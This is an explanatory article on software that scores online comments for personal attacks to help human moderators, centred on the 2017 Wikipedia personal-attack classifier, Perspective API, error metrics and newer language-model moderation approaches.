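# Machine detection of personal attacks in online comments as an aid to human moderators

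## What the systems do and where the moderator comes in

Many news sites, forums and social platforms use software to look for personal attacks in comments. A personal attack insults, belittles, threatens or harasses a particular person, whether the one addressed or a third party. The software is usually a classifier, a program trained on comments that people have labelled. It gives each new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the site uses to decide whether a human moderator should read the comment and how soon. Some sites now instead use large general-purpose language models, which can judge a comment from written instructions.

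Sites want help mainly because of the volume of comments. In 2017 the New York Times had 14 moderators for about 12,000 comments a day, or more than 850 each, and opened comments on only about a tenth of its articles, according to Roberts (2017) in *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI*. The Financial Times used to close some comment sections at weekends because it had too few moderators, according to *Keeping the conversation clean*, part of a series sponsored by a moderation vendor. Comments are also delayed if a person must approve each one, so a reply written at midnight may appear after everyone has left the discussion.

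Moderators also have to read the abuse itself. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) studied Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's unit Jigsaw. One of their interviewees said that grouping comments by score "really lightens up the mental load" of expecting something awful at any second.

### One comment, from posting to decision

Suppose a reader called Dana writes, under an article about cycle lanes, "Only an idiot would believe that, Martin." The site runs Talk, a commenting program for news publishers, with the settings described in The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Talk sends the text to Perspective API, which returns a score of, say, 0.91. That is above the site's threshold for a likely attack, which is 0.8 by default, so Talk gives Dana a warning and one chance to rewrite the comment.

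If she changes the comment to "I think you have this wrong, Martin" and the new score falls below 0.8, the comment appears at once and no moderator needs to see it. If she posts the original anyway, Talk keeps it off the page and puts it in the review queue, the list of comments waiting for a moderator's decision. The moderator sees the comment and its score and publishes or rejects it.

A Perspective score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is, as Rieder and Skop explain. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. The score is easy to misread as a measure of severity. For example, the settings guide for a Perspective plugin from Discourse, a maker of forum software, describes a score of 1 as "extremely toxic".

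The meaning of a score also depends on how the developers combined the judgements of their annotators, the people they recruited to label comments. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) trained classifiers for Wikipedia in two ways. In the first, a score of 0.7 predicts that seven in ten annotators would call the comment an attack. In the second, it means a 70% chance that most annotators would.

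The scoring step is changing. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw is closing Perspective API at the end of 2026. Discourse had already found that ready-made toxicity models flagged too much on its more lenient forums, and planned to let administrators write their own instructions for a language model. The steps for handling a comment after the model has judged it stay much the same.

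### Ways of dividing the work

The software may only sort comments. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version, in which moderators receive comments in descending order of score. They work down the list as far as their review capacity allows, meaning the share of all comments they have time to read. Disqus' *Toxic Mod Filter* only tagged comments as "toxic". Moderators could sort by the tag, but it didn't hide any comments. CNN (2017) reported that The New York Times stopped sorting comments by order of arrival and instead sorted them by how likely they were to be approved.

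Moderators make every decision under this arrangement, at least for the comments they reach. They don't always follow the order on the screen. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, found that some handled reports from people before reports from software, while others cared only about emptying the queue.

Some systems flag a comment after publication, which leaves it visible until a moderator reviews it. The Discourse plugin could alert moderators to posts already on the forum, with a suggested threshold of about 0.9. Other systems hold the comment back. On Twitch, the live-streaming site, a tool called AutoMod withholds suspect chat messages until a moderator approves or denies them. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) reports that AOL's comment sections use both methods. Software there either marks a comment "publish and moderate", so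 that it appears at once and a professional checks it, or holds it for approval. The moderator makes the final decision in each case. With flagging, a user may read an insult before a moderator does, while holding comments back may keep a harmless one unseen for hours.

A site can also let the safest comments through unread. The New York Times planned to do this with some of its comments in 2017, according to Digital Trends. Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, has described a system that decides most comments automatically. Of roughly 20,000 comments a month, it accepts about 90% and rejects 2%. Just under 10%, or fewer than 2,000, are uncertain and go to a human editor. The score is final for an automatically approved comment unless a reader later reports it.

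A warning before posting, like the one Dana saw, lets the writer decide what to do. Discourse suggested a slightly lower threshold for warnings (0.85) than for flags. That seems sensible, since a needless warning delays the writer a few seconds but doesn't take up a moderator's time, as a needless flag does.

Automated removal means that software hides or deletes a comment without a person deciding on it first. Reddit's Rules Hub, which uses language models, offers this option. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), moderators write the rules and choose whether a suspected violation is sent to the queue, filtered or removed automatically. They can test a rule on old posts first and check the logs afterwards. Reddit, which has 130 million daily users according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation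 by intent* (2026), does not yet consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in its larger or more complicated communities.

### Counting the errors

Take 100 comments, of which 10 are personal attacks. A classifier flags 12 of them, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless comments | 4 | 86 | 90 |

The 4 harmless comments the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 2 attacks it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of all attacks that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but can lower recall, because the classifier flags fewer attacks as well as fewer harmless comments.

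Simple accuracy is a poor measure of performance. This classifier labels 94 comments in 100 correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 90 correctly.

The base rate, the share of all comments that are attacks, is 10% in this set. Real sites usually have far fewer attacks. Wulczyn and colleagues put the rate at around 1% for Wikipedia's discussion pages, and Kivlichan and colleagues give about 2.5% for toxic comments in a large collection from some 50 news sites. A lower base rate can sharply reduce precision. If the same classifier meets 1,000 comments with the same 10 attacks among them, it still catches 8, but at the same error rate it flags 44 of the 990 harmless comments, so precision drops from 67% to 15%.

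AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. The 10 attacks and 90 harmless comments in the toy set form 900 such pairs. If the attack scores higher in 855 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers because it needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate. But because it ignores both, a high AUC does not guarantee that most flagged comments will be attacks.

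Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives ten comments a score of 0.8, about eight of them should be attacks. Perspective's scores are not calibrated in this way for a real site. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 were correct for that even mix. On a site where 1 comment in 100 is toxic, and the comments are otherwise similar, the same score would mean a probability of about 4% by Bayes' rule. The score can still put comments in a useful order, but it is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a comment is toxic.

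A tool already in use can let many hateful messages through and also block many harmless ones. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, a 2025 audit of Twitch's AutoMod, found that the tool missed up to 94% of hateful messages on some datasets. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words for purposes such as teaching.

### Four labels that overlap

All these figures require a right answer for each comment, and that answer depends on what the annotators had to look for.

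A personal attack belittles a particular person, as in "Martin, you obviously never learned to read." Harassment often involves repetition. "Still here, Martin?" is fairly harmless once, but it becomes harassment if the same user posts it under everything Martin writes for a month. Toxicity is a broader label for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion, so "this whole thread is crap" can count as toxic even though it attacks no one in particular. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. "People of that faith make terrible neighbours" is a mild example that names no one and contains no rude words.

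A classifier learns whatever separated the labels in its training data, so a tool built for one category measures another badly. A toxicity score used to find personal attacks would probably flag the remark about the thread, which would be a false positive. It would probably miss "Still here, Martin?", because Perspective scores each comment alone and the harassment lies in the repetition. Training data for personal attacks can also mix categories. Wulczyn and colleagues asked their annotators one question about "a personal attack or harassment", so a classifier trained on the answers cannot distinguish personal attacks from harassment.

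The mismatch can be large. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 across the thresholds the researchers tried, compared with 0.73 for the toy classifier above.

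Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists narrower scores for insult, threat and identity attack separately from toxicity, and the insult score is the more natural choice for personal attacks. Sites have not always explained a label the way the tool defines it. Disqus told its publishers that a toxic comment has at least two of four properties, including trolling and adding nothing to the conversation, but the tag came from Perspective, whose annotators had used a different definition.

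### Why a person usually keeps the decision

One reason to have a moderator review flagged comments is that attacks are rare. When 1% of comments were attacks, 44 of the 52 comments the toy classifier flagged were harmless. A moderator can clear those 44 in a few minutes, but automated removal would have deleted them along with the 8 attacks. A much higher threshold would avoid flagging most of the 44, but it would also miss more attacks.

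Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw itself advised against fully automated moderation because models will always make some mistakes. The Coral Project took the same position when it added Perspective to Talk in 2017, calling its approach "machine-assisted, not machine-run". It judged the service far from ready to make decisions alone, but useful for finding the comments most in need of attention.

Moderators also apply a site's own standards, which a general score may not match. Barnoy compared the software's first sorting of ten uncivil AOL comments with professionals' final decisions. They agreed on six, including both personal attacks. Ten comments from a dataset that the company supplied cannot establish a rate of agreement, and the software's "publish and moderate" category was never meant as a final decision. But the disagreements show that a professional's check can change the outcome.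 The volume of comments and laws that require platforms to remove clearly illegal content also create pressure to rely on the software.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers most often measure how closely a classifier or a language model reproduces the labels that annotators gave to a set of comments. The resulting precision, recall and AUC apply to the mix of comments the researchers collected, which may differ greatly from the mix on a given site. In annotation experiments, researchers change what the annotators see, for instance by adding the parent comment (the one being replied to), which can show whether context alters their judgments. In error analyses, they sort a classifier's mistakes by cause, which shows where it fails more reliably than it shows how often. In an audit, researchers send chosen comments to a system from outside, which can expose unequal treatment of different groups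 even when the system's owner discloses nothing.

None of this involves a moderator at work. Simulations come closer by calculating how many errors remain when a person reads a given share of the comments, though Kivlichan and colleagues assume that the person is always right. Experiments with human reviewers can test that assumption and show whether seeing a score makes people faster or more accurate.

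Studies of working sites capture real moderators under real workloads, but cause and effect are harder to separate. Rajadesingan found in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* that the New York Times opened comments on more articles when it brought in AI-assisted moderation. The timing alone cannot prove that one change caused the other. Records of automated removal show what happens when nobody checks a comment before it is deleted, but a wrongful deletion tends to come to light only if the comment's writer notices and complains.

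## The Wikipedia study: from crowd labels to a classifier

Nobody could read all 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages to find out how common personal attacks were. Wulczyn and colleagues, at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, paid people to label about 116,000 of them and trained a classifier to label the rest. They published the data and code, so others can inspect each step. Developers of newer classifiers use more elaborate ways to process text, but they still have to decide which comments to label, what to ask annotators, how to handle disagreements between them and where to set the threshold.

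### Picking the comments

Wikipedia's editors hold their discussions on talk pages, one for each article and each user. Anyone can edit a talk page, and editors usually remove an attack quickly. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore compared each saved version of a page with the next and treated the added text as a comment, which captured many attacks that a copy of the pages on any one day would miss. Filtering out bots and template messages cut the collection from 95 million comments to 63 million, dating from 2004 to 2015. Some of the worst attacks are probably still missing, because Wikipedia can withdraw a saved version from the public record if it contains a personal attack.

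In a random sample of 37,611 comments, about 340 (0.9%) were attacks. The sample was representative of Wikipedia comments but included few attacks for training a classifier. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. About 13,200 (16.9%) of the added comments were attacks.

More than 97% of the attacks in the labelled data therefore come from the second sample, and were written by people whom an administrator had caught at some point. Kinds of insult that administrators usually let pass would be scarce in the training data.

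### Asking the question

The annotators worked through CrowdFlower, a company that distributed small paid tasks online. They answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" by ticking one or more of these options:

- yes, aimed at the person receiving the message ("you suck")
- yes, aimed at somebody else ("Bob sucks")
- yes, but the comment reports or quotes it ("Bob said Henri sucks")
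- yes, of some other kind
- no

Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That makes the labels more consistent, but not necessarily closer to Wikipedia's policy on personal attacks. For the study they reduced the answers to yes or no, so a user who quotes an insult to complain about it can count as an attacker. The project's code repository, Wikipedia Detox, also has a command for training a separate model on attacks against the recipient.

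Each annotator first had to pass a test of ten comments that the researchers had already labelled. After that, one task in ten was a hidden test, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% had to stop. This rule excluded about the worst 2% of annotators. In all, 4,053 people took part, and at least ten labelled each comment, without seeing the comment it replied to.

Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

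alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose 12% of all labels are "attack". Two labels drawn at random from the whole set would then differ 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21% of the time. With an alpha of 0.45, two annotators reading the same comment would differ about (1 − 0.45) × 21% = 12% of the time, and so agree 88% of the time.

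This explains why *When Large Language Models Do Not Work* (Chen and Yu, 2025) reports a much higher figure for the same labels. Its mean agreement of 0.90 is apparently not corrected for chance. Most comments are plainly harmless, and annotators easily agree on those, but that agreement adds little to alpha because alpha corrects for chance.

Wulczyn and colleagues called the agreement score of 0.45 in line with similar studies. Robert Munro (2017), writing on his blog, considered it good for a task like this and noted that three to five labels per comment were more usual than ten. Munro worked at CrowdFlower, so he was not a neutral judge, but the number of labels matters because, at this level of agreement, one person's answer is unreliable and the average of ten is much steadier. Annotators can also disagree because a comment is borderline, rather than because they were careless. *What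 Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites earlier research on offensive language in which comments with low agreement were not always badly annotated.

### Turning text into numbers

To turn each comment into numerical input for a classifier, Wulczyn and colleagues split it into short overlapping fragments called n-grams. One version used single words and pairs of words, and the other used runs of one to five characters.

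A model that uses whole words may have learned a large weight for "idiot", but it probably has none for the misspelling "idiiot", so the insult adds nothing to the score. A model that uses characters can still detect much of the word. The two-letter fragments of "idiot" are *id*, *di*, *io* and *ot*, and all four also occur in "idiiot", as do the longer fragments *idi* and *iot*. People often misspell swear words, by accident or to get past a filter, so a character-based model has an advantage in comment sections.

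The researchers tried two types of model. Logistic regression learns one weight for each fragment, adds up the weights of the fragments in a comment and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A multi-layer perceptron, a simple neural network, can also learn that certain fragments matter in combination. The researchers deliberately left out the writer's past behaviour and the rest of the discussion so that anyone could probe the model by typing in a sentence and other sites could use it. However, "Bob called Martin an idiot" and "Martin called Bob an idiot" consist of almost the same fragments and so get almost the same score.

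### Two kinds of training label

If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, the usual approach is to take the majority vote and label the comment 1, as if all ten had agreed. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the fraction, 0.7, as the label.

The choice matters because of how training works. The program compares the model's score for each comment with the label, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Here the loss was cross-entropy. If *y* is the label and *p* the model's score, the loss for one comment is

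−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For the comment with seven votes out of ten, it comes out as follows:

| Model's score | Loss with majority label (1) | Loss with fraction label (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a comment even though three people in ten disagreed with the majority. The fraction label instead makes the loss lowest at a score of 0.7.

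Majority voting also needs a rule for ties. Wulczyn and colleagues counted 11.7% of the labelled comments as attacks. Chen and Yu, who treated a tie as an attack, counted 13.5% in the released data. If the tie rule explains the difference, it changes the labels of about 2,000 comments. Using the fraction of attack votes as the label avoids the problem, since a tied comment is labelled 0.5.

Wulczyn and colleagues tested all eight combinations of two model types, two fragment types and two label types. They trained each on three-fifths of the comments and scored it on another fifth. They measured AUC against the majority vote, and Spearman's rank correlation between the model's scores and the fraction of annotators who saw an attack. Both are multiplied by 100 here, so a rank correlation of 100 would mean that the scores and the fractions put the comments in the same order.

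| Model | Fragments | Label | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Words | Majority | 94.62 | 53.16 |
| Logistic regression | Words | Fraction | 95.55 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression | Characters | Majority | 96.18 | 59.20 |
| Logistic regression | Characters | Fraction | 96.24 | 66.68 |
| Neural network | Words | Majority | 95.25 | 56.11 |
| Neural network | Words | Fraction | 96.15 | 66.33 |
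| Neural network | Characters | Majority | 95.90 | 58.77 |
| Neural network | Characters | Fraction | 96.59 | 68.17 |

Switching from words to characters raised AUC in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The neural network did better than logistic regression in three of four comparisons, by at most 0.7 points.

Fraction labels had by far the largest effect on rank correlation, adding between 7 and 12 points. This is not very surprising, since a model trained on majority votes never receives the fractions it is supposed to reproduce. Fraction labels also raised AUC every time, so they helped to predict even the majority vote. But the smallest gain was 0.06 points, and the researchers gave no margins of error for this comparison. They also used the same fifth of the comments to tune and score the models, which tends to inflate the scores slightly.

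Later work supports fraction labels, with a similar caveat about the size of the gain. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, using datasets on politeness, logical relations between sentences and ambiguous pictures. Training on the spread of annotators' answers brought the models' predictions closer to that spread on all three datasets. Ordinary accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on the sentence dataset but showed no detectable change on the other two. None of the datasets concerned personal attacks.

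The majority vote nevertheless remains in use, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes it as the default for hate speech classifiers. One practical obstacle to using fractions is the cost of collecting several labels for every comment. Some researchers now go further and train a model to predict each annotator's answer separately. Both *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* and *What Majority Labels Hide* include this approach alongside majority votes and fractions.

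### How many annotators is the model worth?

An AUC of 96 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Wulczyn and colleagues collected 20 labels each for 8,000 more comments from the data they had set aside, half chosen at random and half from around blocks. For each comment, they drew ten labels at random to serve as the right answer. They used between one and ten of the remaining labels as a prediction and scored it the same way as the model, which was the best logistic regression. They repeated the draw 25 times and averaged the results.

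| Source of the prediction | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 annotators | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 annotators | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 10 annotators | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Model | 97.19 | 66.02 |

On AUC, the model beats three annotators and ties with five, since its lead of 0.06 is well within the standard errors. On rank correlation, it beats three but not five. The researchers' summary that the classifier is as good as three annotators combined is therefore cautious. Even ten people reach only 71 when they predict the answers of ten others (bottom of the right-hand column), so the model's 66 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

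Part of the model's advantage on AUC comes from its finer-grained scores. One annotator can only answer yes or no, so many comments tie, and AUC counts a tie as half a success. Averaging three annotators' answers allows only four possible scores. The model can give every comment a different score, so it has few ties.

The number of people the classifier is judged to equal also depends heavily on the method of comparison. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) analysed the same classifier again but compared each prediction with one randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority of ten. It also measured performance by cross-entropy, combined the human labels in a statistically optimal way and drew a different sample. By this method the classifier was worth 4.24 annotators as it stood and 7.63 after calibration, with wide margins of error. The earlier figure of three people therefore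 applies to only one test, and both tests used paid annotators, not Wikipedia's administrators.

The simple 2017 method still compares fairly well with language models at reproducing these labels. Chen and Yu tested twelve language models on personal attacks, using a balanced selection of the same data, and found AUCs between 0.80 and 0.944. Because the selections differ, the figures can't be used to rank the methods, and newer language models have since replaced those twelve. The Wikipedia classifier was also trained on labels from the same crowd, which gave it an advantage.

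### From a high AUC to a list of flagged comments

To count attacks, the researchers needed a threshold score above which a comment would be classified as an attack. They chose 0.425, which produces equal numbers of false positives and false negatives on randomly sampled comments. These errors cancel out in the total, so the share of flagged comments matches the share of real attacks even though many individual decisions are wrong. This threshold suits counting, but a site with moderators might choose a different one.

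At a threshold of 0.425, the classifier caught 63% of attacks (its recall) and flagged 0.34% of harmless comments (its false-positive rate). In a million comments with 9,000 attacks, close to the rate in the random sample, it would catch 5,670 attacks, miss 3,330, and flag about 3,370 harmless comments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,670 | 3,330 | 9,000 |
| Harmless comments | 3,370 | 987,630 | 991,000 |
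| Total | 9,040 | 990,960 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 5,670 ÷ 9,040, or 0.63. More than a third of the flagged comments are harmless, although the classifier wrongly flags only about one harmless comment in 300.

The cause is that attacks are rare, with one for every 110 harmless comments. If attacks were as common as in the sample of comments made around blocks, the same two error rates would give a precision of 97%.

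A high AUC doesn't rule this out, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. An AUC of 97.19 means that a harmless comment scores higher than an attack in 2.81% of pairs. If that figure held for the million comments above, an attack would on average have nearly 28,000 harmless comments ranked above it. Attacks that the model scores very low raise this average. Most attacks have far fewer harmless comments above them, since the 5,670 that the classifier catches all score above 0.425, and only 3,370 harmless comments score that high.

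The exact figures are less certain than they look. The random sample held only about 340 attacks, and the researchers set the threshold on the two-fifths of the data they had kept out of training. If attacks were spread evenly, that portion held around 135 of them, so chance alone could move the recall by about eight percentage points in either direction.

The result is still useful to a moderator. In announcing the study, the Wikimedia Foundation reported 24,000 discussion edits a day. At the rates above, a moderator would have about 220 flagged comments to read each day, about 140 of them attacks, and the classifier would miss about 80 other attacks. The Foundation also warned that the research covered only blatant attacks in English and that the model was not very good at identifying threats, which may be the attacks a site's operators most want to find.

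### How often moderators acted

Wulczyn and colleagues then ran the classifier over the comments from 2015. Within seven days, 11.3% of flagged comments led to a warning or a block for the writer. Since only 63% of flagged comments are real attacks, they divided 11.3% by 0.63 and estimated that 17.9% of attacks led to a warning or a block.

The division assumes that every warning or block came after a real attack. Of 1,000 flagged comments, 630 would be attacks and 113 would be followed by a warning or block. The share of attacks followed by a warning or block is 113 ÷ 630 = 17.9% only if all 113 are among the 630. But someone who writes a rude comment that falls short of an attack may well attack another person the same week and be blocked for that. If this happened after 5% of the 370 false positives, it would account for 18 or 19 of the 113, and the estimate would drop to 15%. If administrators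 acted equally often after false positives and real attacks, the estimate would be 11.3%.

The attacks that the classifier missed were probably milder or more veiled, so administrators may have acted on them less often, and including them might also lower the figure. Including the versions that Wikipedia withdrew from the public record would probably raise it, since attacks bad enough to hide probably led to more blocks. The estimate of 17.9% is thus plausible but on the high side for the comments in the collection.

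The 17.9% figure is much too low as a measure of how often anyone acted on an attack, because it leaves out deletion. *WikiConv* (Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed the full history of the talk pages, including deleted comments. Within a day, someone other than the writer had deleted nearly 33% of toxic comments and over 82% of severely toxic ones. These figures depend on Perspective API's toxicity scores, so they cannot be added directly to the 17.9%, but they undercut the claim by Wulczyn and colleagues that less than a fifth of attacks led to any action. Thain and Dixon worked on both papers.

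### Attacks come in clusters

Attacks in the 2015 data also clustered. Of the comments immediately before and after an attack on the same page, 15.6% were attacks too, compared with 0.7% of those next to a harmless comment. With five comments on each side, the figures were 8.3% and 0.8%.

Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that one attack may provoke another. If so, a moderator who stepped in early could prevent several, which would be a strong argument for fast detection. But attacks would also cluster if one angry person posted repeatedly or if a topic made everybody bad-tempered, so the clusters alone don't show that attacks provoke each other. The researchers left the question of retaliation to later work.

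Moderators can use the pattern whatever its cause. The classifier misses more than a third of attacks, and the comments next to a flagged one are a promising place to look for the missed ones.

Watching particular accounts would be less effective. Almost 80% of the attacks in 2015 came from more than 9,000 users who had each made fewer than five. Just 34 users, with more than 20 attacks each, were responsible for almost 9%, so dealing with them would help noticeably but leave most attacks. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, comments from unregistered users were six times as likely to be attacks, but registered users wrote about two-thirds of all attacks.

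The researchers therefore proposed using classifiers to triage comments for review and in dashboards that show the state of a discussion, but they did not test either use with moderators. Qu, Thain and Hua (2019) later presented WikiDetox Visualization, a tool meant to help Wikipedia's community find and moderate toxic comments in time.

### Whose judgement the labels represent

Wulczyn and colleagues thought the annotators were perhaps the biggest challenge for their method. They knew little about the 4,053 people who had supplied the labels, though Munro pointed out that others could use the released data to check whether annotators' backgrounds affected their answers. These people might disagree with Wikipedia's own community about what counts as a personal attack. An editor may take "you clearly haven't read the sources" as normal criticism, while a stranger hears an insult. A stranger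 may also miss an insult that refers to an old quarrel only regular editors remember.

The researchers' own views also affected the labels, because annotators had to pass test questions whose answers the researchers had written. Only about 2% were excluded, so the effect was probably small.

This uncertainty applies to all the results above. A recall of 0.63 means that the classifier found 63% of the comments the crowd called attacks, but Wikipedia's administrators might have chosen different comments. More annotators from the same source would make the labels steadier but no closer to the administrators' view. Wulczyn and colleagues asked, "Who defines the truth for the property in question?" They also asked, but did not answer, how much a classifier would change if other people supplied the labels and how a biased classifier would affect the community that used it.

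## Tests of later models on labelled comments

The Wikipedia classifier of 2017 learned a weight for each word fragment. Most later classifiers are transformers that developers fine-tune on labelled comments, and some sites now give a language model the site's rule along with the comment. The newer designs handle language much better but don't always agree more closely with annotators. In the largest test from 2026, two recent language models did worse than a small, older classifier.

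### How a rule gets into the model

| | Word-fragment model | Fine-tuned transformer | Language model with a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Fragments of the comment | The comment as an ordered sequence of word pieces | An instruction, the site's rule and the comment |
| What labelled comments teach it | A weight for each fragment | Adjustments to a network that has already learned from ordinary text | Often nothing, since the rule is in the input |
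| What comes out | A score | A score | A label, often with a probability or a written reason |
| How a site changes the rule | Label comments again and retrain | Label comments again and retrain | Edit the text and test the result |

A transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of a text using the pieces around it as context. Developers first train it on a large body of ordinary text, for example by making it predict missing words. They then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled comments until its output works as a score for toxicity or insults. The network takes word order into account, so "Bob called Martin an idiot" and "Martin called Bob an idiot" can now get different scores. The training on ordinary text also helps with rare insults. "Halfwit" appears in much the same places as "idiot" in ordinary text, so the network can treat the two alike even if hardly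 any labelled comment contained "halfwit".

In both older designs, the rule is implicit in the model's weights. As Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, a change of policy can therefore require new labelled data. Suppose the site with the cycle-lane article decides to allow "Only an idiot would believe that, Martin", because it mocks a belief, but still wants to stop "You're an idiot, Martin". Moving the threshold won't reliably separate the two, because it makes the site stricter or more lenient about every comment. The site would have to get many comments labelled under the new rule and retrain the model.

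With a language model, the site can add a sentence about beliefs to the rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input as three texts joined together:

prompt = instruction + policy + content

The model then uses that prompt to estimate the probability that the content violates the policy. In that system, it returns this probability with a label and its reasoning. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) wrote a rule for a test on Wikipedia talk pages. The rule covers insulting, belittling, threatening or harassing remarks aimed at a person, including a third party, but exempts disagreement and criticism of edits. The model answers A for yes or B for no.

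One-letter answers are not enough to rank comments for a review queue, so Yue and Vance read the probability that open models gave to each answer letter and, in a separate prompt, asked Anthropic's Claude models for a rating from 0 to 100. Both numbers can serve as scores, but they are not automatically calibrated.

Supplying the rule as text predates today's language models. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) trained a classifier on comments paired with rules from their Reddit communities, called subreddits, so that users could see which rule a comment broke. *CPL-NoViD* (2023) phrased the task as a question to a model, "Does the last comment violate the subreddit rule?" General-purpose models can now attempt this without labelled examples for the rule.

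A site can also give the model past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five most similar earlier comments, with the moderators' verdicts, and added them to the input. *Case as Judge* (2026) puts the policy itself into an editable library of cases, so that moderators can change the rule by changing the cases, without retraining the model or rewriting a prompt. But a model can take in only so many examples at once. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used ten examples for each of ten labels with open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and these exceeded the limit, so each post needed three calls.

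### Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after working with the Wikimedia Foundation on the Wikipedia classifier. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, was trained on 38 million records and eventually covered 18 languages. Its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb, and Jigsaw reported a peak of 500 million requests a day.

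A site sent a short text and received a toxicity score. It could also request scores for severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and profanity. Jigsaw defined each of these attributes in one sentence but did not explain how they differed or how they related to toxicity as a whole.

The published definition of toxicity also differed from the one that annotators applied. The published definition required a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could apply the label if either part held. "What a daft idea" is a little rude but would drive few people away, so annotators could label it toxic in the training data even though it did not meet the definition that sites had read. The assumption that toxic comments make people leave is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev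 and others (2025) in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

Perspective's scores could mislead a moderator because they were adjusted to an artificial mix in which half the comments were toxic. They could also mislead because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. Comments in the Wikipedia attack data average 461 characters, so many of them exceed the limit, and an insult in the last line of one of these would not have affected its score.

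Jigsaw also retrained the model without providing version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates in an online group but said it could not cover all of them there. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark. A news site with a fixed threshold could have seen its review queue shrink in the same way and mistaken this for an improvement in its readers' comments.

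Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were general critiques. Of the other 223, 83 tested Perspective as a detector, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models. Some of this work was circular because researchers trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then judged them by how well they matched Perspective, so a classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes got a better result.

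This damaging record doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its competitors. According to the review's limitations section, Perspective's failures are "unusually well documented" because Jigsaw published training data, model descriptions and its own bias tests. Nobody has comparable evidence about closed commercial tools. The review also cites a 2025 comparison by Tonneau and colleagues in which Perspective did very poorly at detecting hate speech under realistic conditions but still beat the academic models.

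Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped considering requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new tools with it. A site that wants to make the same comparison on its own comments has to score them with Perspective before it closes.

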